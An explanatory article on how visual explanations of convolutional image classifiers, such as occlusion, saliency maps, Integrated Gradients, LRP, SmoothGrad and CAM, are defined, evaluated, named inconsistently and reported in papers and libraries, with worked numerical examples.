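# How visual explanations of convolutional networks are named, evaluated and reported

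## What a visual explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "Pomeranian" or "car wheel". A visual explanation is a second picture, usually a coloured overlay on the first, that marks the parts that supposedly mattered to the answer. Researchers use these overlays to check whether a classifier is responding to the object or only to its surroundings. Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. One of them set a record in the 2012 round of ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that nobody clearly understood why such networks performed so well. Their paper contains one of the simplest visual explanations and a network that can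 serve as an example.

### From pixels to probabilities

The network takes an image crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a 7 by 7 grid of learned weights for every channel. The network slides each filter across the image two pixels at a time, and at each stop it multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights and adds up the products. The result is a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative values to zero, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and evens out the strength of the responses across maps, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Four more layers do much the same to the feature maps from the layer before, and the last one produces 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells, with each cell summarizing a large part of the image.

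Those 9,216 numbers go into two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of everything beneath it. Out of the last layer comes one number per class, the logit. Logits can be any size and sign, so a final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes. A class's probability therefore depends on every other class's logit as well as its own.

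Anyone with the weights can repeat this computation, but it is hard to understand the decision from the weights themselves. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, contrast linear regression, where a user has only a few coefficients to inspect, with deep networks, which have millions of parameters. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the step from the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer alone uses 9,216 × 4,096 weights, or about 38 million. The effect of a weight also depends on the image. A regression coefficient does the same thing to every input, while a weight deep in a network has no effect when the image leaves the unit feeding into it at zero. Researchers can draw the first-layer filters as pictures because those filters act on pixels, but weights in higher layers act on feature maps and can't be drawn as directly.

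### Covering things up

An explanation map is an array with one number per pixel or region, offered as an account of a classifier's output. Some methods fill the array with input gradients (how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel), others with attributions (a division of the score into one contribution per pixel). Occlusion, the method in Zeiler and Fergus's paper, needs no gradients or access to the weights. It covers a patch of the image with a grey square, runs the network again and records the class score, then repeats this with the square in each position across the image. It then colours each position by the score recorded there.

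Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when they covered the dog's face with a square. With the face hidden and the ball still in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

They plotted the probability that remained, so that low values mark the important places. Later work generally plots the fall instead. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write it as

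$$A_i = s(x) - s(\bar{x}^i)$$

where $s$ is the softmax probability of the class, $x$ the original image and $\bar{x}^i$ the same image with a patch centred on pixel $i$. They slid a patch of 29 by 29 pixels over a 224 by 224 image in steps of three. That makes 66 stops across and 66 down, or 4,356 runs of the network for a single map, which they then stretched back to the size of the image. On a photograph of a freight car, one position of the patch took the probability from 0.832 to 0.391, so the map's entry there is 0.441.

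### What the recipe leaves open

The procedure doesn't specify the patch size. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested five sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels, on simple pictures of a tennis ball on an empty background, where the right answer is obvious. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because they covered too little of the ball to change the score much. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch until it was bigger than the ball. Users seldom know in advance the size of what the network depends on, so no default is safe. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular method that builds its maps from a network's feature maps, includes occlusion maps for comparison, at six mask sizes from 10 to 90 pixels. It chooses 35 based on how the maps look, as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. Very small patches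 don't help. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which replaces a patch with sampled pixel values instead of grey, tried one pixel at a time. The output still changed, but it was hard to tell whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

The step matters because it sets the map's resolution. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers of very large images, runs occlusion with patch and step both equal to a seventh of the image's side, so the patches don't overlap and the map has 49 cells, compared with 4,356 in Agarwal and Nguyen's. With a smaller step, many patches cover each pixel, and their results have to be combined. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) averages over all the patches that cover the pixel. A plain sum would give less weight to pixels near the border, because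 fewer patches cover them.

The colour of the patch is the most awkward choice, because the patch is supposed to represent absence and no colour does that. In one image from their work on satellite and aerial imagery, Klotz and colleagues covered part of some farmland with a black rectangle, and the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Read literally, the map would count the covered farmland as evidence against farmland. More likely, the training images contained no black rectangles and the network responded unpredictably to this one. Agarwal and Nguyen found something similar when they greyed out irregular pieces of the background around the freight car. The probability fell to 0.003, although the car was still clearly visible.

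A fill can also fail by hiding too little. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A standard classifier that got 92.3% of the originals right still got 26.4% right when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it, 8.9% when a generative model painted in plausible background, and 4.4% when they used random noise. Noise hid the bird best, but it looks unnatural in a photograph, so the ranking doesn't settle which fill to use. Filling with "zero" is also ambiguous, because many networks first subtract the average colour of the training images, and a zero is black before that subtraction but grey after it.

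A visual explanation also depends on the target score, the model output being explained. This can be a logit or a probability, and the choice can change how important a patch appears. If a network has only two classes, with logits 4 and 2, the first class has a probability of 0.88. A patch that raises the second logit to 4 without changing the first lowers that probability to 0.50, so a probability map for the first class marks the patch and a logit map doesn't. If the logits are instead 10 and 2, and a patch lowers the first to 8, the logit map records a fall of 2, while the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. The target score also depends on which class is chosen. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the correct class. *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction* (Herzog et al., 2025) and Fleuret's course handout *Visualizing the processing in the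 input* track the class that the network predicted. The two classes are the same when the network is right. When it is wrong, a map for the predicted class helps explain the mistake, while a map for the correct class explains the score of the answer the network should have given.

The last step is post-processing, which covers everything done to the raw numbers before anyone looks at them or scores them. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give each pixel a relevance between 0 and 1 and colour it with "jet", a scale running from blue for the lowest values to red for the highest. A common way to put values in this range is to rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, but this discards the size of the effect. A photograph in which no patch changes the probability by more than 0.002 gets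 the same bright red as the freight car. Some maps show important regions in blue instead. In the occlusion maps of the *Grad-CAM* paper, blue marks the places where covering the image lowers the score for "tiger cat".

### One decision, or one unit

A map like this concerns one image and one output. It is easily confused with pictures usually called feature visualizations, which also come from the network and look like parts of animals, but show what a unit inside the network responds to in general. *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) describes the standard method, activation maximization. It starts from an initial image, works out which small change to the pixels would raise the unit's activation, makes that change, and repeats. The resulting image is synthetic, often has extreme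 pixel values, and doesn't correspond to any photograph the network was asked to classify.

Zeiler and Fergus also have pictures of this second sort. For a given feature map, they found the nine strongest responses across the ImageNet validation images and projected each back to pixels. Second-layer maps responded to corners and edges, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer maps to dog faces and birds' legs. One fifth-layer map responded to the grass behind the objects.

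Their occlusion experiment shows why it is useful to distinguish visualizing a feature from explaining a decision. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", was most sensitive to covering the wheel. Someone who took the picture of the strongest feature for an explanation of the decision would have pointed to the text. Existing terminology can blur this distinction. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) lists occlusion under "feature visualization methods".

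### Faithful and plausible

An explanation map can be good in two different senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language processing, but its terms carry over easily to images. A map is plausible if it looks right to a person or matches what a person would have marked, and faithful if the marked regions are the ones the model used.

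An explanation map can be faithful to the classifier and still look wrong to a person. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a once-standard benchmark, had a photographer's copyright watermark at the bottom. Organizers and entrants missed this for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that one classifier had come to depend on the watermark and got at least one horse right only because of it. The explanation map for that classifier faithfully highlighted the watermark, where a person would have expected it to highlight the horse.

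If another method had produced a map highlighting the horse for the same classifier and photograph, the map would have matched any human annotation of the animal. It would still have been a false explanation of the classifier's decision, since the classifier was using the lettering in the corner. This second map is hypothetical, but it is the case to worry about because a viewer would have no reason to question it.

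The classifier in the story was an older kind of model, not a convolutional network. The researchers also tested a neural network, and its prediction and map stayed the same when they removed the watermark. But *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a deep network trained to pick out horses as anomalies among ImageNet pictures, and some of its heat maps highlighted the watermarks.

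Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists the usual methods, comparing the explanation with human highlights or asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has an independent record of what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem for language models, where researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions and reach conclusions that can vary with the task and the model.

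### Two questions to put to a paper

Two papers that use the same word may not mean the same computation. Mohamed and colleagues warn that "relevance map", "attribution map", "sensitivity map" and several other names are used interchangeably. Even a name as concrete as "occlusion sensitivity" is ambiguous. Zeiler and Fergus use it for a map of the remaining probability. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses nearly the same name for the relative fall, $1 - p^M/p$, where $p$ is the original probability and $p^M$ the probability under the mask. It adds this up over all the masks and divides by the map's total. For the one patch on the freight car, the remaining probability is 0.391, the fall is 0.441 and the relative fall is 0.53. The choice between the fall and the relative fall hardly matters within a single image, because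 they differ only by a constant factor. It matters across images, since a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 is a small fall but a large relative fall.

Papers also differ in whether they give enough detail for a reader to repeat the measurement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a user study built on visual puzzles, reports a window of 20 by 20 pixels, a step of 10, a fill of zeros, rescaling to between 0 and 1, the jet colour map, and an equal blend of map and image. Zeiler and Fergus say that their square is grey, but neither their 2013 preprint nor the 2014 conference version gives its size, step or exact shade. Estimating these settings may not be enough, at least for a reader who wants to score the maps. When Bansal and colleagues made a 53-pixel patch one pixel larger or smaller, the maps were nearly identical, but the scores for how well they located the object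 varied by about 10%.

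## The term "saliency map" and the quantities it names

Vision researchers used the term "saliency map" in work on visual attention before it was applied to explanations of classifiers. In 1998, Itti, Koch and Niebur used it for the output of a computer model that compares each place in a scene with its surroundings in colour, brightness and orientation, and combines the differences into one map of where a person is likely to look. A red coat in a grey crowd, for example, gets a high value. The map depends only on the picture, and researchers can check it by tracking people's eye movements.

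Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the phrase for something else. Their "class saliency map" ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one class. They start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products. In such a classifier a large weight, positive or negative, marks an important pixel. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to any particular image it behaves roughly like a linear classifier, and the weights of that approximation are derivatives:

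$$w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the input gradient, where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. If the gradient is 4 at some pixel, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.04. Computing the whole gradient takes one backward pass, whereas the freight car's occlusion map took 4,356 runs of the network.

Simonyan and colleagues didn't display the gradient as it stands. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and they took the absolute value of each and kept the largest:

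$$M_i = \max_k |w_{i,k}|$$

where $k$ runs over the channels. The map therefore has no negative values. For the pictures in the paper they also averaged ten such maps, made from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, so a reader who programs only the formula will get somewhat different pictures.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" describes the marked pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and says one can expect them to lie on the object. The paper also uses the maps to outline objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. The expectation that marked pixels lie on the object is reasonable, but the definition doesn't require it. A classifier that identifies horses by a watermark, for example, should have a large gradient on the watermark.

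### How a score would change, and what made it up

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investing example to show why a gradient is enough to answer only one of two natural questions. Suppose that over ten years every dollar in fund A becomes $1.05 and every dollar in fund B becomes $10. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs only these two rates, which favour B. The other question is where the investor's final money came from. If the investor put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from A and $10,000 from B.

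The rates correspond to the input gradient. To get the amounts, one multiplies each rate by what went in, and the same operation on an image is gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution and the product of gradient and input a "global" one. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes the same distinction between the sensitivity of the output to very small changes and a decomposition of the difference between two outputs. These labels are confusing because most of the field uses "local" for the explanation of one decision and "global" for an account of the whole model. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, uses "local" in that way. A gradient-times-input map is therefore global in Ancona and colleagues' sense but local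 in the more common one. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts Ancona and colleagues' meaning and notes that another is in use. The terms "input gradient" and "attribution" avoid the ambiguity.

### Integrated Gradients

Gradient times input works for the two funds because their rates never change, but in a network the rates do change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Yet the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0, so $x$ is responsible for all of it.

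Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline, a reference image that stands for the absence of anything to see. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual image $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

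In the one-variable case with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in output. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

The attributions always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It rules out many maps but still leaves more than one possible. Their example is a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients assigns the whole increase to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path. A method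 from the economics of cost sharing switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input one half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

### Three pixels, several maps

These quantities can differ widely even for a classifier with three pixels. Suppose the weights are 1, 4 and −2, the pixel values are 5, 0 and 1, and there is no added constant. The score is then 5 + 0 − 2 = 3.

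| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 4 | −2 | not meaningful |
| Absolute gradient | 1 | 4 | 2 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 2 has the highest gradient. Gradient times input gives it a value of zero, and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of ones gives it the most negative value, making it the strongest evidence against the class. On a typical overlay, with positive values in red and negative values in blue, the pixel would be red for the gradient, blank for gradient times input and blue for Integrated Gradients.

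All three results are correct, and each can be checked by hand. Raising pixel 2 by one unit takes the score from 3 to 7, a bigger change than a one-unit change to either of the other pixels would produce, so the gradient is correctly largest there. Pixel 2 has the value 0 and adds 4 × 0 to the score, so gradient times input correctly gives it a contribution of 0. Integrated Gradients compares the image with one of all ones, which also scores 3 (1 + 4 − 2). Relative to that image, the actual one gains 4 from a brighter first pixel and loses 4 from a darker second pixel, while the third is the same in both. The Integrated Gradients values are therefore 4, −4 and 0, which sum to 0 because the two scores are equal.

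Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and three related methods give the same attributions in a linear model if they share a baseline of zero. In such a model, the attributions of any group of pixels also add up to the change in score from setting that group to zero. In a nonlinear network, none of the five methods can have this second property for groups of every size, because one number per pixel cannot record that two pixels matter only together.

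Ancona and colleagues compared two methods on a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. On a picture of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high values to the empty space in the middle, and a method that blanks out one pixel at a time did not. Which map looks better to a person may depend on whether they count the hole as evidence for a zero. When the researchers removed pixels in the order given by each map, following the single-pixel method had the larger effect at first, but following Integrated Gradients had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They explain this by suggesting that no single pixel in the hole matters much, but a group of them does.

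### Relevance propagation and SmoothGrad

Two other methods often appear under the same heading. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output. It starts with the score of the chosen class, which it calls relevance, and hands it down from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. In the version known as the ε-rule, each unit $j$ divides its relevance among the units beneath it in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

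$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of the lower unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, including its bias. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when $z_j$ is close to zero. In the three-pixel classifier, the output has a relevance of 3 and the pixels contribute 5, 0 and −2 to it, so their relevances are 5, 0 and −2.

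This is the gradient-times-input map again, and the match isn't limited to the toy example. Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule and gradient times input give the same map in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, as long as $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore. They credit earlier papers with the same result. Many convolutional networks are of this kind, so a study that compares "LRP" with "gradient times input" on one of them may be comparing a method with itself. With other nonlinearities the two methods give different maps, and in Ancona and colleagues' tests the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful maps with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks. LRP also has other rules, which treat positive and negative inputs differently. A paper therefore needs to state the rule, the value of $\epsilon$ and the network's nonlinearity,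 because the name "LRP" alone doesn't identify the computation.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a way of cleaning up a gradient map. Input gradients tend to look like speckle, because the slope of a deep network can differ a good deal between almost identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise $g_k$ to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

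$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+g_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is still a gradient, not an attribution. For the three-pixel classifier it would be 1, 4 and −2 with any amount of noise, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 noisy copies and a standard deviation of 0.15. That standard deviation is considerable if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and negligible if they run from 0 to 255, so the number is of little use without the scale. The result also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3.

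### What the baseline does

In Integrated Gradients, a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network does with it, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero, which is a problem when the object being classified is black, such as a black cat.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and suggest a black image for object recognition. With such a baseline, completeness means that the attributions add up to roughly the whole score. Other baselines are also common. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* mentions black images, white images and the average of the two, and leaves it to the user to choose carefully.

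The choice of baseline can change both the order and the signs of the attributions. Suppose that pixel values in the three-pixel example run from 0 for black to 5 for white. From a black baseline the attributions are 5, 0 and −2, as before. From a white one they are 0, −20 and 8. The first pixel's attribution falls from the highest of the three to zero, because that pixel is itself white, and the third pixel's goes from the only negative value to the only positive one. The third pixel has a weight of −2, so brightness there lowers the class score. The pixel is slightly brighter than black, which lowers the score a little, and much darker than white, which raises it more. From a baseline halfway between black and white, the attributions are 2.5, −10 and 3. A reader who sees only one of these maps can't work out which baseline was used.

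*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) is devoted to this question. Yang and colleagues' comparison includes a method from that article, a version of Integrated Gradients that replaces the fixed colour with randomly perturbed references. Another variant uses pictures from the training set. Averaging over many baselines avoids the blind spot for a single colour, but it is still a choice of baseline. In the linear example, averaging the black and white results gives 2.5, −10 and 3, the same as the grey baseline. Yang and colleagues also tried recalibrating attributions by finding valid references for them. This improved the results of the integration methods on all three datasets, which is decent evidence that the usual references could be improved.

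Gradient times input has a hidden baseline, which is whatever image an input of all zeros represents. If an engineer changes the three-pixel classifier to subtract 1 from every pixel and add 3 to the score to compensate, every image gets the same score as before. But the inputs are now 4, −1 and 0, and gradient times input gives 4, −4 and 0, the same as Integrated Gradients from a baseline of ones. Real networks commonly subtract an average colour in this way, so a paper that uses gradient times input has to describe its preprocessing for others to reproduce its maps.

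### Signed and absolute values

Simonyan and colleagues discarded the sign of the gradient, and many later papers do the same, often without mentioning it. This can change how the pixels rank. In the example, the order is pixel 2, pixel 1, pixel 3 by signed gradient, but pixel 2, pixel 3, pixel 1 by absolute gradient.

Ancona and colleagues object to absolute values because they hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, and they left Simonyan's map out of their comparison for this reason. In their tests, setting pixels with negative attributions to zero could raise the score, so the sign carries information. But they also found that all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign on Inception V3, a large network for photographs. The signs in a map of a network that size may therefore be mostly noise, even though the distinction they are meant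 to show is real.

Yang and colleagues tested the choice directly with BackX, a benchmark in which the experimenters insert the evidence themselves and so know where it is. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet. In part of the training images, they blended in a watermark and changed the label to a fixed target class. Training on these images gives a network a backdoor, meaning that it outputs the target class when the watermark is present. With the watermark at half visibility, this worked on 100% of the marked test images in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and on 99.8% in ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 94.3% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, from 97.3% to 97.0% on GTSRB, and from 72.4% to 71.7% on ImageNet.

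A good map for the target class should mark the watermark. To compare signed and absolute maps, Yang and colleagues took as many top-ranked pixels as the watermark covers and computed two scores:

- Trigger recall is the share of the watermark that falls within the selected pixels. A random map would on average reach a recall equal to the fraction of the image that the watermark covers.
- Attack success rate is the share of images that still get the target class after the experimenters replace the selected pixels with those of the clean original. Here a lower number is better.

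Yang and colleagues found that absolute values gave better results on all three datasets for the three methods they class as gradient-based (the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad, and a combination of Grad-CAM with gradients). Taking absolute values made little difference for Grad-CAM alone. Integrated Gradients and its relatives fell in between, and depended less on absolute values when the images were darker on average. The paper shows the size of these differences in a chart without giving the values in the text, so the direction of the effect is easier to cite than its magnitude.

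They suggest that gradient methods capture how strongly a pixel influences the output, regardless of direction. The three-pixel example shows why this would favour absolute values. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the score. If the watermark is dark at that point, its darkness supports the target class, and the pixel belongs at the top of the list despite its negative gradient. Integrated Gradients partly corrects for this by multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$, which is negative for a pixel darker than the baseline. With a black baseline, no pixel can be darker, so the correction never applies.

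Whether absolute maps are better depends on the task. In BackX the task is to find strong evidence for a class, and a map loses little by confusing evidence for the class with evidence against it. But an absolute map could not show a radiologist which parts of a scan spoke against a tumour. Absolute values also destroy completeness. The attributions 4, −4 and 0 add up to the true difference in score, which is zero, while their absolute values add up to 8. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the signs for the integration methods.

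They also call for a single agreed setup for such comparisons, including the target score, but their own paper is inconsistent about that score. The main text recommends using the integration methods to explain logits, while the appendix on settings lists those methods as explaining probabilities. For the sample pictures, the appendix describes the gradient methods as explaining probabilities, although the main text and the settings both assign them logits. Anyone repeating the benchmark would have to ask them which score they used for each method.

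### What a library returns

Most people who publish a saliency map compute it with an existing function, whose defaults determine what the map contains. For example, the `Saliency` function in Captum, a library of explanation methods for the neural network framework PyTorch, returns the absolute value of the gradient unless the user turns off the `abs` option. For the three-pixel classifier, it returns 1, 4 and 2 by default, and 1, 4 and −2 with `abs` off.

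Xplique's *Saliency Maps*, a documentation page for another library, describes taking the absolute gradient and then the maximum over the colour channels, which is the full 2013 recipe. In *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, a documentation page for a third library, tf-keras-vis, the gradient modifier defaults to "None" and the finished map is rescaled by default. But a tf-keras-vis source-code page has the absolute value as the default modifier. The two pages may belong to different versions, or one may be out of date. Readers therefore can't tell from "we computed saliency maps with tf-keras-vis" whether the map had signs, and authors would need to give the version and the options they set.

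All three libraries use "saliency" for the gradient or its absolute value, and none of these functions multiplies by the input or takes a baseline. Even if the libraries agreed on a default, readers who learned the term from them would still expect a gradient when a paper mentions a saliency map, and in much of the literature they would be wrong.

### How surveys and papers use the word

Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, writes that attribution maps and saliency maps are technically synonyms, and lists relevance scores, feature contributions and importance maps as other names. *Robust Explainability* treats the terms similarly and adds sensitivity to the list. These lists describe how people use the terms, but as definitions they would conflate sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, with contribution, which is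 how much of the total output is due to that input.

Ancona and colleagues use "relevance" and "contribution" as other names for an attribution, but "saliency map" to mean the absolute gradient. An LRP map is therefore a saliency map only under the broader usage.

Akhtar's survey also sorts methods into families. It notes that "saliency map" is usually used for methods built on a network's internal activations, and "attribution map" for methods that carry the gradient all the way back to the pixels. The survey puts Grad-CAM and LRP in the saliency family, and puts the gradient of Simonyan and colleagues, which brought the term "saliency map" into this field, with the attribution maps. Ancona and colleagues nearly reverse this, calling LRP an attribution method and Simonyan's map a saliency map. Akhtar also co-developed BackX, which calls all nine of its methods attribution methods, including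 Grad-CAM.

The meaning of "saliency map" can change within a single paper. *Leveraging deep learning and explainable AI for effective liver tumor classification* (Alfarhood, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP, Grad-CAM and "Saliency Maps" to CT scans, so the term names one of three explanation methods. (SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, using an idea from game theory.) In the paper's review of earlier work, the term covers the output of an unrelated tool for skin lesions and of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to altered copies of the input. The paper's summary of the field lists saliency maps next to "gradient-based visualizations" as though the two were different, but a reader who knows the 2013 definition would take them for the same thing.

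### Counting saliency maps in oral-cancer research

Loose wording causes the most trouble when someone tries to count how many studies use each method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) covers 127 studies that used AI to classify photographs of the mouth. Of these, 47 described at least one method for explaining the classifier. The review reports Grad-CAM in 31 studies, attention maps in five, saliency maps in three, SHAP in three and LIME in one. Two more studies explained their results with similar past cases. A study could fall into more than one category.

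The article reports saliency maps in only three studies (2.4%). Gradient maps in the sense of Simonyan and colleagues may be that rare in this field, but the article doesn't define "saliency maps", although it describes how Grad-CAM works. The three studies may have computed input gradients or used the phrase for some other heat map. A single reviewer selected the studies, and no second person verified the work at any stage, so where a study's own wording was vague, its category depends on one person's reading.

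Under Akhtar's broad definition, Grad-CAM maps are saliency maps too, so at least 31 of the 127 studies used saliency maps. Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights different parts of the image, would presumably also count. The total stays at 31 if the eight entries for attention and saliency maps all come from studies that also used Grad-CAM, and rises to 39 if there is no overlap. That is 24.4% to 30.7% of the studies, or ten to thirteen times the published figure for saliency maps. Adding SHAP and LIME raises the upper limit to 43 studies, or 33.9%, assuming those studies drew their results as maps over the photographs.

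Even these limits cover only the methods that the review names. The counts in its text add up to 45, including the two studies that used past cases, but 47 studies had some form of explanation. At least two studies must therefore have used a method that the review doesn't name, possibly another kind of heat map.

The review's categories are defensible, since readers interested in the choice of method will want Grad-CAM counted separately from gradients. But if someone compared its 2.4% with the figure from another review that counted every heat map as a saliency map, the gap would look like a difference between medical fields. To prevent this, both reviews would have to state which computations they counted as saliency maps and how many studies appear in more than one category.

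## Grad-CAM and the variants reported under its name

Grad-CAM was by far the most common method in the oral-cancer review. Unlike "saliency map", the name refers to one published formula, but it doesn't fully specify how a map was made. Users have to choose a layer and a score before applying the formula, and some authors change the weighting but keep the name. On several popular networks, Grad-CAM also gives the same map as two methods with other names.

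All of these methods work on feature maps instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of a typical network has hundreds of these maps, each with perhaps 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. The methods weight each map by how much it matters to a class, add up the weighted maps, and enlarge the coarse result to the size of the photograph.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the first of these methods, class activation mapping or CAM, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, a step called global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into logits. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the weight between feature map $k$ and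 class $c$. The logit is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second form only changes the order of the additions. Its bracket holds one number per cell, and those numbers are the CAM:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The average of this map is the logit, so CAM is an attribution to cells rather than pixels. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, so in their version the cells add up to the logit. They set the layer's bias to zero because it hardly affects accuracy. Their formula keeps negative values.

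Networks with a different ending must be modified and retrained. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of VGGnet and AlexNet with a new convolutional layer and the pooling step, then trained the networks again. The share of ImageNet validation images with a wrong top label rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% with two extra convolutional layers. The maps also explain the modified network, a drawback for anyone who wanted to understand the original.

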